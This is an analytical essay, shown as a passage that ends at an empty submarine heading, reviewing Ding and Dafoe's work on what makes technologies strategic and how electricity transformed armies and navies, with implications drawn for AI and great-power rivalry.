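# Ding and Dafoe on strategic assets and AI as a general-purpose technology, 2019 to 2023

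## What questions were the two papers written to answer?

Political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have written two papers on technology and state power. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) set out when a government should treat a good or technology as "strategic", meaning that it needs attention from the highest levels of the state because firms and separate armed services, left to themselves, will handle it badly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) used the history of electricity in armies and navies to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) might change military power. Both papers apply ideas from economics to the rivalry between large states, above all the United States and China.

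Ding began this work as a doctoral student in international relations at the University of Oxford and a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe had founded there in 2018 and then directed. Ding's *Research* page lists an earlier report on China's AI plans, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Dafoe's background was in the study of war and peace. According to the Oxford Martin School's profile of Allan Dafoe, he was a professor at Yale before 2016 and worked on peace between great powers. In 2021 GovAI left the university and became an independent non-profit with Dafoe as its president, according to the *GovAI Annual Report 2021*. By the time the electricity paper appeared in print, Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University and Dafoe had moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and one of the leading developers of AI.

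Ding and Dafoe posted a draft of the strategic assets paper on the preprint server arXiv on 9 January 2020 and a revision on 31 May 2021, and *Security Studies* published the article online three days later. They posted a draft of the electricity paper in June 2021, and the *European Journal of International Security* published the final version on 7 February 2023.

The strategic assets paper changed between draft and publication. In the abstract of the 2020 draft, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe complained of "analytical confusion, flawed heuristics" and of people who use the word "strategic" to push their own agendas. They promised three cases: the Avon, a British jet engine, in the 1950s; the US-Japan technology rivalry in the late 1980s; and AI. The published abstract no longer lists the Avon, and its claims are more modest. Ding and Dafoe concede in it that their framework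 cannot resolve debates about strategic assets, and they offer it as a vocabulary for conducting those debates better.

### The policy setting

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative released its findings on Chinese trade practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against trade practices it judges unfair. The report was one of the first moves in a trade war. Tariffs on steel and soybeans drew most of the attention, but Ding and Dafoe open their article by noting that the report mentioned "Made in China 2025" 116 times. This industrial plan, issued by China's State Council in May 2015, gave priority to ten "strategic industries", among them robotics and high-end machine tools, new-energy vehicles, and biopharmaceuticals.

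In October 2018 the US Treasury Department began a pilot programme to examine foreign investment in "critical technologies" more closely. The category included defence equipment and a broad group of "emerging and foundational technologies" that, as Ding and Dafoe point out, the government had not defined. A list can settle the case of a missile part, but the technologies at issue were ones that nobody had thought to list yet.

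The vagueness mattered because the label brings money and political attention, which gives every industry a reason to claim it. It was also an old problem. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin wrote that the controversy over strategic goods had already lasted thirty years, and in 1991 the economist David Teece described people who "know a strategic industry when they see one". Ding and Dafoe's article did not end the controversy. In April 2022 *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, still raised the question in its executive summary of what exactly "strategic technologies" are and where the United States should stop restricting them.

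### Three earlier answers

Ding and Dafoe sort earlier definitions of a strategic asset into three camps. In one, a good is strategic if an army can use it in war, or if industry can turn it into something an army can use. This view underlies much export control policy, especially in the United States. But almost anything can help a war effort. Soldiers need food, for example, but that alone does not make wheat a matter for the head of government. Ding and Dafoe want to separate how useful food or weapons are in a war from how far a single country controls their supply, and a definition based on military use conflates the two. It can also miss technologies that are used mainly in the civilian economy, on which the army's budget depends.

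Other scholars ask whether a country could manage without the good. Norrin Ripsman and Jean-Marc Blanchard, who studied whether trade ties restrained the great powers in 1914 and 1936, used a test of this kind. Roughly, a good is strategic for a state that needs it and could not replace lost imports with substitutes or purchases from other suppliers. This avoids the wheat problem, since most countries can buy wheat from another supplier. But a test based on cut-offs is little help in judging a technology that a country makes for itself. The country may be investing far too little in it even though no enemy can withhold it.

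Strategic trade theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, comes closer to that second worry. It starts from industries where scale and experience lower costs so much that the world market has room for only a few firms. The standard example is large passenger aircraft. The surviving firms can earn unusually high profits, and a government that subsidises its own firm early enough may capture them for its country. Some versions add industries whose know-how spills over to other firms nearby. Unlike the other two approaches, the theory explains why a free market might produce the wrong amount of something. But it is about firms and national income, and largely leaves out blockades and quarrels between an army and a navy. Paul Krugman, one of its founders, also came to doubt that governments could pick the right industries in practice. That doubt applies equally to any theory of where a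 state should step in, including Ding and Dafoe's.

### Externalities

Ding and Dafoe take from economics the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so that whoever takes the action does not weigh it fully. Suppose a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. One more hive would cost her £100 a year and bring in £80 worth of honey, so she decides against it. The extra pollination would have been worth £50 a year to the neighbour. Her decision saves her £20 a year but leaves the two of them together £30 a year worse off.

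Economists usually apply the idea of externalities to private firms. Ding and Dafoe extend it to the armed services, which have their own budgets and missions and do not fully share one another's interests. One of their examples is the German navy and radar. A navy deciding how much to spend on radar, and whom to tell about it, will think first of its ships. It has much less reason to consider radar's value to the air force, even though that value matters to the country as a whole. No market is involved, but the navy overlooks benefits to others, as the beekeeper does.

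Ding and Dafoe want the highest levels of the state to address externalities, the costs and benefits that don't fall on an asset's buyers and sellers. An externality alone doesn't make an asset strategic. The asset must also be important, and the gains or losses must fall on one nation rather than its rivals. The three older camps either left externalities out of their theories or considered them only in commerce. Externalities also explain why a vital good may need no special treatment, because the government has nothing to correct if buyers and sellers already bear the full costs and benefits.

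### General-purpose technologies and their slow returns

Some technologies produce benefits for others on a very large scale. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called them general-purpose technologies in a 1995 article and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. Ding and Dafoe draw three defining features from the literature on these technologies. A general-purpose technology keeps improving over a long period, spreads to many uses in many sectors, and has strong complementarities with other technologies, so its full benefits arrive only when people redesign other things around it.

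The second feature requires a technology to have varied uses, not just a wide range of users. Ding and Dafoe (2021) drew this distinction in the earlier draft, *Engines of Power*. Screws are used in nearly every industry, but always to fasten things together. A computer can store records, calculate statistics and entertain people. Ding and Dafoe admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars count aircraft as a general-purpose technology, but they leave aircraft out because aircraft engines have few applications outside flight.

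Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw that general-purpose technologies create many externalities. A firm that builds a better motor collects only part of what the motor is worth to the factories that use it. A firm that designs a new machine around the motor enlarges the market for motors, but the motor makers do not pay it for doing so. Each firm therefore has a reason to invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole, and to wait for the other to invest first.

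In a steam-powered factory, a single central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. An owner could replace the steam engine with an electric motor and keep the rest, but Ding and Dafoe, relying on Warren Devine's history of the change from steam to electricity, explain that this saved very little energy. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Unit drive required better machine tools and a new system for distributing power through the building. With the shafts gone, managers could standardise the flow of work and expand the plant, and mass production followed.

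Many manufacturers were reluctant to rebuild a factory layout that still worked. By the measures Ding and Dafoe cite, including the share of factory horsepower that came from electricity and the adoption of unit drive, American electrification began to spread rapidly only in the 1920s. They describe this as four decades after the dynamo (a machine that generates electric current) and the incandescent light bulb, but elsewhere in the same article they date the dynamo to 1866, more than fifty years before the 1920s.

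The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American firms had by then been buying computers for years with little visible return, and the economist Robert Solow had joked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that somebody in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos. In his account, a general-purpose technology raises productivity after a long run of small improvements, gradual adoption and inventions in neighbouring fields, all of which depend on one another. The gains from computers eventually appeared in the statistics, which supports his account, but two or three cases are weak evidence of how long the next delay will last.

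Countries also differ in how well they get through the delay. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers. In the draft, they attributed part of the United States' larger economic gains from computing to its universities' faster adjustment to the demand for computing skills. Both countries were rich and technically advanced, so access to the invention can hardly explain the gap.

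### From strategic assets to military power

Economists had studied general-purpose technologies for years, but scholars of international politics had written little about them. When Ding and Dafoe searched the JSTOR archive of academic journals in April 2020, they found 365 articles that used the term "general purpose technology". Of these, 262 were in economics and 33 were in political science and international relations combined. They also noted that a systematic review of sixty cases of military innovation did not mention electricity. Yet comparisons between AI and electricity were common. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had popularised the line "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech, and by January 2020 a search for the exact phrase returned about 37,000 results. Ding and Dafoe thought that people were repeating the comparison without examining it.

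In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe class AI mainly as infrastructure, a technology that benefits much of the economy or military while those who pay for it capture only part of the gain. They put electricity, for the years 1890 to 1920, in the same class. They list it only as an economic example and give radar as the military one, which is odd because their later paper, *Engines of Power*, in effect argues that electricity belongs under both.

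The remaining question was whether leading countries or laggards would gain more. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, two scholars of international relations, had suggested that technologies led by private industry could spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so narrow the gaps between their militaries. The history of the factories gave Ding and Dafoe a reason to doubt this. A government can buy a dynamo abroad in months, but it takes far longer to acquire the electricians, suppliers and power stations that make it useful.

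## What makes a good or technology strategic?

Ding and Dafoe turn their definition of a strategic asset into a short formula, which *The Logic of Strategic Assets* gives as:

Strategic level of asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance covers both military and economic value. Oil that fuels a navy ranks high, while cotton for high-end fashion ranks low. Externality measures the costs and benefits that fall on others. Nationalization, the third factor, measures how far the externality stays inside one country rather than also reaching its rivals. The name is awkward because the factor has nothing to do with state ownership.

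Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because an asset needs all of them to be strategic. If any factor is zero, the result is zero. The article gives no scale for measuring the factors, so the scores below are invented and run from 0 to 9.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| ITER fusion project | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
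| Aircraft engines | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 |

An army needs machine guns badly, but it knows this, pays for them and gets the benefit itself, so the head of government has nothing to correct. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in France. Its results could benefit people far beyond the laboratories that do the work, but rivals would share the gain. Aircraft engines score reasonably well on all three factors. Adding the three factors would rank the three assets equally, and would lead the head of government to give machine guns attention they don't need.

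The formula can rule out an asset that has almost none of one factor, but it cannot rank two middling ones, because their order can depend on the scale used to score them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 9, one asset scores 1, 9 and 5, for a product of 45, and another scores 2, 5 and 5, for a product of 50. On a scale from 1 to 10, every score would be one point higher, and the products would be 120 and 108. The first asset would then rank above the second, although neither asset had changed.

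### Nuclear weapons

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that nuclear weapons may score low on externality, a surprising result given that few things matter more to a state. If the armed forces already want the weapons as much as the country needs them, they will ask for the money and look after the weapons, leaving no shortfall for national leaders to correct. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the formula.

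The early history of the bomb partly supports those readers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and atomic weapons in the Second World War, emphasises support from national leaders. German scientists were ahead in 1938, when they split the uranium atom, but Hitler dismissed the German bomb effort, while Roosevelt gave the American one top priority. Participants in the Manhattan Project later said that the United States could never have built the bomb under peacetime limits on federal spending. In Japan, the army and navy ran separate atomic programmes and shared little, although very few people were qualified to do the research.

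In the early 1940s the bomb probably scored high on externality, because it was too expensive and uncertain for one service to take on alone and its value to the country went well beyond that service. By the 1950s the American army, navy and air force were competing for nuclear missions, so a low score for buying more warheads looks reasonable. Using the weapons involves a different externality, because a commander who fires one to save his troops may bring retaliation on his own country's cities. The formula scores the asset as a whole, but a single asset can involve several decisions with very different externalities. The surprising result mostly disappears if one instead scores a particular decision, such as developing, buying or using the bomb.

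### The cumulative logic

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an important externality can arise. One is the cumulative logic, in which an early lead, large scale or long experience makes it very hard for others to enter a field. Aircraft engines are an example, and stealth fighters are a military one.

A company that wants to build a large jet engine must spend heavily for years before it sells any. Engineers learn much of what they need to know by building earlier engines, and established makers can spread their development costs over thousands of sales. A newcomer must match their quality without the same experience or customers. Private investors will usually stay away, even if the country would gain skilled suppliers and a secure source of engines for its air force. When China's C919 airliner entered commercial service in 2023, it used imported engines.

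The same barriers matter when a company is about to fail. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 over the cost of its RB211 engine, and a Conservative government that disliked state ownership took over the engine business. The creditors had no reason to consider the harm to Britain of losing a capability it might never rebuild. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* points out that uranium is different because one country's purchases do not create barriers for the next buyer.

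High barriers alone do not create an externality, though. If the owners of an engine company could collect all the gains from a lasting lead, they would have enough reason to invest. The argument also depends on a good part of the gain going to suppliers, taxpayers or the armed forces, and that share is the hardest to measure.

### The infrastructure logic

The infrastructure logic applies to technologies with widely shared benefits, such as the steam railway in civilian life and radar in the armed forces. Radar can warn airfields of a raid, aim a ship's guns, find submarines and guide bombers through cloud. No single service has a reason to pay for all of these uses.

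*Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) ranks some German radar designs of 1939 among the best in the world and calls Chain Home, the British network of warning stations, a "dead end technology". But the British had connected their stations by telephone to control rooms that could direct fighters towards incoming bombers. By September 1939, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, Britain had a working air defence system, while Germany had a few radar sets and no effective organisation for using them.

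The German navy had never told the air force about its early-warning radar. When the air force found out, the navy tried to disrupt the air force's dealings with the firm that built the sets. Relations were still poor on 18 December 1939, when an air force radar operator on the island of Wangerooge detected 22 British bombers on their way to attack warships at Wilhelmshaven. He telephoned the fighter base at Jever, where staff replied that naval radar showed nothing and that the British would hardly attack in such clear weather. German fighters first engaged the bombers about an hour after his report. They still shot down twelve, so the delay did the Germans little harm that day.

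These events are good evidence that one service will keep a useful technology from another, but weaker evidence that such secrecy explains why Britain did better. The German air force had its own radar sets in the field by September 1938, so the navy's secrecy cannot have held it back for long after that. Britain also expected bombing raids and wanted warning of them, whereas Germany was planning to attack. The Pentagon study gives this difference as a reason for Germany's weaker interest in radar.

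British success also fits the theory imperfectly. The Tizard Committee, which steered the early research, belonged to the Air Ministry. One service developed radar well for its own mission without having to weigh what radar could do for the others. The American and Japanese records fit better. American radar research lagged before the war because nobody directed the separate efforts, and it sped up once the government created top-level agencies to coordinate science for the military. The Japanese army and navy never coordinated properly and sometimes built incompatible radar systems.

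### The dependency logic

An asset follows the dependency logic if a country cannot do without it, has few substitutes for it, and buys it from suppliers whom politics or war could cut off. The externality in this case is negative. A fertiliser company that imports its raw material from the cheapest source saves money but makes the country a little more vulnerable to a blockade. Neither the company nor its competitors are charged for that vulnerability, so together they import more from the risky source than is good for the country.

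Ding and Dafoe use Chilean nitrate in the First World War as an example. Before 1914 Germany relied on nitrate shipped from Chile for fertiliser and explosives. The British navy then cut the route, and German farms and shell factories had to compete for what remained. Britain also bought nitrate from Chile, but its supply was much safer after its navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands in December 1914. Nitrate was therefore far more strategic for Germany than for Britain.

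Nitrate's strategic level also changed during the First World War. German chemists had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air by the Haber-Bosch process, and the chemical company BASF had opened the first plant in 1913. The government and industry expanded production and converted the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Germany fought on for four years, though its farms went short of fertiliser. A government that had looked only at trade figures in 1913 would have seen the dependence on imports but could easily have missed how quickly a substitute might arrive.

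### Oil and the choice between logics

Oil fits all three logics. Wells, pipelines, tankers and refineries need a great deal of capital and experience, which protects established producers. Oil-fuelled engines improved transport across whole economies and changed what armies, navies and air forces could do. Many countries also have to import oil. In 1941, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* notes, the United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and that summer it cut off the supply. The cut-off hurt Japan badly but did not make it give way. Japan's leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and also went to war with the United States. The comparison with oil is still popular. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, prefer it to nuclear technology as an analogy for computer chips and AI.

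Winston Churchill faced a conflict between two of the logics when he took charge of the British navy in 1911. Oil made warships faster than coal did, was much easier to load, and required fewer stokers. But Britain had almost no oil, and it had some of the best steam coal in the world, in Wales. Converting the fleet would improve the navy but make it dependent on distant suppliers. Churchill went ahead, and told Parliament in 1913 that safety in oil lay in variety of supply. The next year the government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company.

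The decision burdened more than the navy. Soon after the war began in 1914, soldiers from British India landed at the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect the company's refinery and pipeline. This illustrates why such a choice belongs at the top of the government, where somebody has to answer for the army, the navy and the budget together.

The formula could not have settled whether to convert the fleet to oil. The military gains from oil and the danger of losing the supply both raise its strategic level, so a high score would only have shown the cabinet that oil deserved attention. To decide on conversion, ministers had to compare the gain in speed with the risk at sea and ask how much of the risk they could remove with contracts, storage tanks and a stake in the producer.

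### The United States and Japan in the 1980s

Ding and Dafoe's longest historical case is the American alarm over Japanese technology in the late 1980s. They examine it for false positives, which are assets the government treated as strategic without good reason, and false negatives, which are assets it neglected.

Politicians and executives often pointed to the trade balance. The United States had long sold more high-technology goods than it bought, but in the middle of the decade the official figures showed a deficit. Those figures classed whole industries as high-tech, so they included ordinary products from industries that did a lot of research. When statisticians counted individual products instead, they found a surplus. Neither figure helps much in identifying strategic assets, because a trade balance measures sales, not externalities.

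Machine tools cut and shape metal parts for other machines. In 1986 the Reagan administration, citing national security, persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their machine tool exports to the United States. Ding and Dafoe count this as a false positive because the policy treated all machine tools as strategic. Some advanced tools were hard to replace, but plenty of firms could make a simple lathe. The restraints also put two strategic logics in conflict. They may have reduced dependence on foreign suppliers, but they raised costs for the American factories that used the tools, and machine tools mattered to the wider economy because of those factories.

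The false negatives attracted much less attention at the time. Avtex Fibers, a struggling company in Virginia, made rayon, a textile fibre that had been in use since the early twentieth century and would not have appeared on any list of high-tech industries. Avtex was also the only supplier of a rayon yarn used in the nozzles of military rockets and the space shuttle's boosters. Its managers saw the yarn as a small part of a failing business, but when Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, the Pentagon and NASA had to find money to keep the plant running while they built up a stock.

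Software was a neglected asset of the infrastructure kind. The Pentagon's programs used some 400 programming languages and variants. Each office could choose a language that suited its own project, but this made it harder for the military as a whole to reuse code, move programmers between projects and maintain old systems. This is a less clear case of neglect than Avtex, because officials saw the problem well before the alarm over Japan, though they were slow to solve it. The Pentagon began work on a common language in 1975 and adopted the result, Ada, as a standard in 1983.

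### How much the evidence can support

Ding and Dafoe say that the US-Japan case illustrates their framework but does not test its causal claim. They are right, because they chose the mistakes knowing how events turned out. Avtex stands out because it nearly closed, and nobody has counted the other sole suppliers of the 1980s that stayed in business and caused no trouble. A stricter test would be to score many goods using only what officials knew in, say, 1985, then check whether the high-scoring goods caused more trouble when the government left them alone.

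Some judgments about whether a good is strategic also depend on when they are made. When Intel stopped making memory chips in 1985 under pressure from Japanese competitors, many people feared for the whole American chip industry. That fear looked exaggerated ten years later, when American firms again led the world market, largely through microprocessors. It looked more reasonable in 2022, when Congress voted to spend tens of billions of dollars on bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States.

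*The Logic of Strategic Assets* also does not say how high an asset must score before it deserves a president's time, or how to compare a moderate externality in a vital good with a large one in a less important good. The formula therefore leaves open the Carnegie Endowment study's question of where restrictions should stop, and two people could accept the whole theory yet disagree about most of the goods on a government's list.

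They could also disagree about what counts as one asset. It might be a component such as rayon yarn, a technique, or a whole sector such as machine tools. Ding and Dafoe leave the choice open, though it can decide the result. In 1987 Americans learned that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. Those machines would have scored high, but machine tools as a whole would have scored much lower. Someone seeking protection for an industry can put forward its most impressive product and ask for help for everything else it makes. Assessing individual components avoids this problem, but a modern military uses far too many for senior officials to examine each one.

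Ding and Dafoe warn that identifying a strategic asset does not justify industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). The formula shows where firms or services may be making the wrong decisions for the country. A government may make worse ones, especially if it relies on the affected companies for advice, and other countries may retaliate. The remedy also depends on which logic applies. Subsidies or guaranteed orders might help a company over a high barrier to entry, while common standards and training do more for a technology with many users. A second supplier or a few years' stock would have been enough for a dependency like the one on rayon yarn.

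## What did electricity do to armies and navies?

The strategic assets formula scores one good or technology at a time, so it is little help in working out how a technology with dozens of uses across every service affects military power. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe propose a theory for that case. When a general-purpose technology such as electricity spreads through the armed forces, they call the result a general-purpose military transformation. They treat military branches as economists treat industries. Each branch has to find its own uses for the technology and make its own adjustments.

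Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change fighting power through the combined effect of many military uses, most of them modest. They also expect an indirect gain, because more productive civilian factories can build more weapons. They expect the largest effects to come decades after the invention, since the armed services first need new equipment, skills and chains of command. They contrast this with nuclear fission, which had few military uses, although the bomb changed world politics in ways that nobody foresaw.

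Ding and Dafoe also hypothesize that armed forces with close ties to a strong civilian industry should gain the most from a general-purpose technology. Most uses of such a technology are civilian, so civilian firms train most of the engineers, set the technical standards and pay for most of the improvements. Money or an open-minded admiral may be enough to get one new weapon into service, but a strong civilian industry helps armed forces with all the technology's uses at once.

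### The dispute over levelling

Ding and Dafoe offer this hypothesis in reply to scholars who expected general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps between countries. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that a technology's effects depend partly on how much the public sector drives it. He expected general-purpose technologies, which private firms develop at fairly low fixed cost, to narrow gaps between countries more than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes.

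Horowitz (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that when firms sell a commercial technology abroad, foreign firms copy it for profit, and governments can then draw on their own companies. Railways had great military value in the nineteenth century, but they were also profitable, so dense networks spread and no country kept a lasting lead. Horowitz thought AI might follow the same course.

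He also described an opposite scenario, in which the leaders could keep their advantage because the most important military uses of AI might have no civilian counterpart, or because only the richest countries might be able to afford the computing. He thought countries also had to learn how to use the technology. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together.

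In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz wrote more firmly that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and limit the advantage of being first. But the countries he expected to copy quickly were those with substantial militaries and information economies, a condition close to Ding and Dafoe's own.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz says such technologies spread fast compared with purely military ones, such as stealth aircraft. Ding and Dafoe ask when a military has put a technology to full use, which takes more than buying a single dynamo. Radio could reach every large navy within a few years and still be far more useful to some than to others. Ding and Dafoe's published conclusion is also that existing military gaps persist or widen only if the leading militaries have the stronger civilian industries. A country with a small army and a large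 electrical industry, such as the United States in 1900, ought to gain ground. The remaining dispute is mainly about emphasis. Horowitz worries most about leading militaries that will not reorganise, while Ding and Dafoe look first at civilian industry.

### Death rays, searchlights and radio

To test the theory, Ding and Dafoe examined electricity in armies and navies from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They used engineering journals, histories, and the writings of officers such as Bradley Fiske of the US Navy, who invented more than 130 devices. They compared electricity with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and also disrupted naval warfare, but had few uses.

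Many early forecasters expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1889 one journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1896 another publication predicted rays of destruction. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful enough electrical weapon would bring world peace. The idea lasted into the 1930s, when the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He thought a death ray unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead.

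The French used electric searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870, and other countries soon bought them to guard harbours and forts at night. Electricity also changed naval gunnery. Gun crews had previously aimed and fired separately. Under the new system, called director firing, men in a central "transmitting station" calculated the range with electrical instruments, and a director fired all the heavy guns together with one trigger. About half the British battle fleet had this system by 1914.

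Radio let admirals coordinate ships they could not see, but enemies could jam it or listen in. The Russians jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. In the First World War the British tracked German ships and submarines by their signals. Ding and Dafoe quote a naval historian who judged this tracking the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats, though many historians would choose the convoy system instead.

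This is good evidence that electricity had many military uses, but weaker evidence for Ding and Dafoe's further claim that even the best observers could not foresee them. Fiske wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness whatever. But Ding and Dafoe also report in their 2021 draft that in 1886 he had predicted that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system, with dynamos feeding lights, searchlights and motors. He was largely right. People enjoy collecting failed predictions about death rays more than sober ones about wiring, so a collection of old forecasts probably makes people look more foolish than they were.

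### Factories and war production

Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, through the factories. In the draft, Ding and Dafoe report that electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. The mass production that followed made it possible to equip very large armies. During the First World War the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres to leave more for war production. In the Second World War American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

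The restrictions show that American officials thought a shortage of electricity would hold back the war effort. The aircraft totals show much less, because nobody has separated electricity's contribution from those of money, labour and raw materials. The draft also cites Britain, which had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Electricity did not change enough in four years to explain that increase, but the government had begun ordering aircraft by the thousand.

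Economists do not fully agree about the productivity gain either. A footnote in the draft cites a study of five industrial countries by Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou, who questioned whether electrification had brought the benefits usually credited to it. Ding and Dafoe responded with newer research based on patents. The published article leaves out this discussion and describes the surge in productivity as well documented.

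### How long was the delay?

The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a full part of its operations, although the sets worked well enough to be useful much sooner. Senior officers resisted because radio would let officials on land give orders to captains at sea, who had until then commanded independently. Ding and Dafoe compare these officers to the factory owners who did not want to rebuild a layout that still worked.

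Warships also needed far more electricity as its uses multiplied. According to the draft, a first-class British warship of the 1880s had three dynamos, each supplying 16 kilowatts (200 amps at 80 volts). After the Second World War, a single ship generator could supply 1,000 kilowatts. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

Ding and Dafoe also trace when particular uses entered service and when they became common. The table lists their dates and adds submarines from elsewhere in their article.

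| Technology | Enters service | In wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | about 20 years |
| Electric gun firing in the British navy | early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | about 40 years |
| Submarines in the leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |

Ding and Dafoe describe the submarine's delay as relatively short, but by these dates naval radio took only a year longer. Radio's delay is much longer if counted from 1888, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but then the submarine's delay should also be counted from its early prototypes. Electrically driven submarines had appeared by the mid-1880s. Only gun firing shows a delay as long as the theory predicts.

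Ding and Dafoe date the army's electric firing of guns to the American minigun of the 1950s and its use in Vietnam. A motor-driven machine gun has little in common with the central control of a battleship's guns, and including it makes the delay longer. They also date the arrival of radar to the 1940s, although Britain had a working radar network in 1939.

Part of the long delay also follows from how Ding and Dafoe define the end of a transformation. They date it to the point when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, which for electricity they put in the Second World War. A technology with fifty uses will almost always take longer to meet that test than a technology with one, even if each use catches on as quickly as the submarine did.

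### Soldiers, electricians and alternating current

Ding and Dafoe rely largely on American evidence for the claim that militaries depend on civilian industry. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills made about $100. Fiske had complained in 1896 that most of the navy's good electricians left for civilian jobs. Even leading militaries relied on volunteer reserves of engineers to run their electrical equipment through the First World War.

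The army's coastal forts also depended on civilian industry's choice of electrical current. Before 1898 the army preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, while civilian power companies were changing to alternating current. Transformers can easily raise the voltage of alternating current for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. A fort that stayed with direct current needed its own power system, and the cost of these separate systems grew. The army eventually accepted the civilian standard.

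Both examples show dependence convincingly, but the pay gap also suggests a problem for the hypothesis. A strong civilian industry trains more electricians but also bids them away from the army. The army benefits only if it can get them back when it needs them, through reserves, contracts or conscription. Ding and Dafoe recognise this, writing that a military has to manage an uneven distribution of talent.

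British wartime records provide some evidence of the same pull. Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Among those who argued that their civilian work served the national interest, electrical workers made up a far larger share than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. The files cover only one county, however, and its mix of industries may have shaped the result.

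### Britain and Russia

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether a stronger industry produces a military advantage. They calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off those imports, Russian firms could not replace them.

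Electricity's effects on the First World War seemed to appear within weeks. In August 1914 two Russian armies invaded East Prussia. The Germans destroyed one at Tannenberg and captured about 100,000 men. One Russian army had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. Russian officers lacked the training and equipment to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could listen to their marching orders. Britain had an effective wireless system and used some of its best electrical engineers to intercept German signals.

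Bad communications hurt the Russians at Tannenberg, but a weak electrical industry is only one possible cause. The battle came in the first month of the war, too early for the loss of imports to matter much. Germany had one of the strongest electrical industries in the world, yet in France that same summer its high command lost touch with its advancing armies, and the French read German radio messages sent without encryption. Britain's codebreaking success also owed something to Russia, whose navy recovered German codebooks from the wrecked cruiser *Magdeburg* and passed one to London.

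The Russian military's own history supports the hypothesis better. In *Government and Growth in Imperial Russia, 1870–1886*, Coopersmith (1992) describes an army and navy that kept pace with the West in electrical work while civilian industry lagged. In 1874 the Russian navy was the first in the world to adopt the new Gramme generator. Military schools trained thousands of technicians, far more than all the civilian schools. Half the active members of Russia's main electrical engineering society in 1885 worked in or for the military. This was enough for searchlights and electrically detonated mines, but by 1914 the armed forces needed many more telephones, radios and trained operators. This is roughly what Ding and Dafoe's theory predicts.

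But Coopersmith also gives reasons to blame Russia's general condition. Officials took six years, and had to involve the state senate, to decide who should pay for electric lights in one St Petersburg police building. For most public services, fifteen to twenty years passed between a city council proposal and final approval. Electricity did comparatively well, since 115 Russian cities had electric utilities in 1910 and only 40 had sewage systems. Russia was catching up, growing 3.25% a year between 1885 and 1914 according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, but it was still much poorer than Britain.

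### What the submarines can rule out

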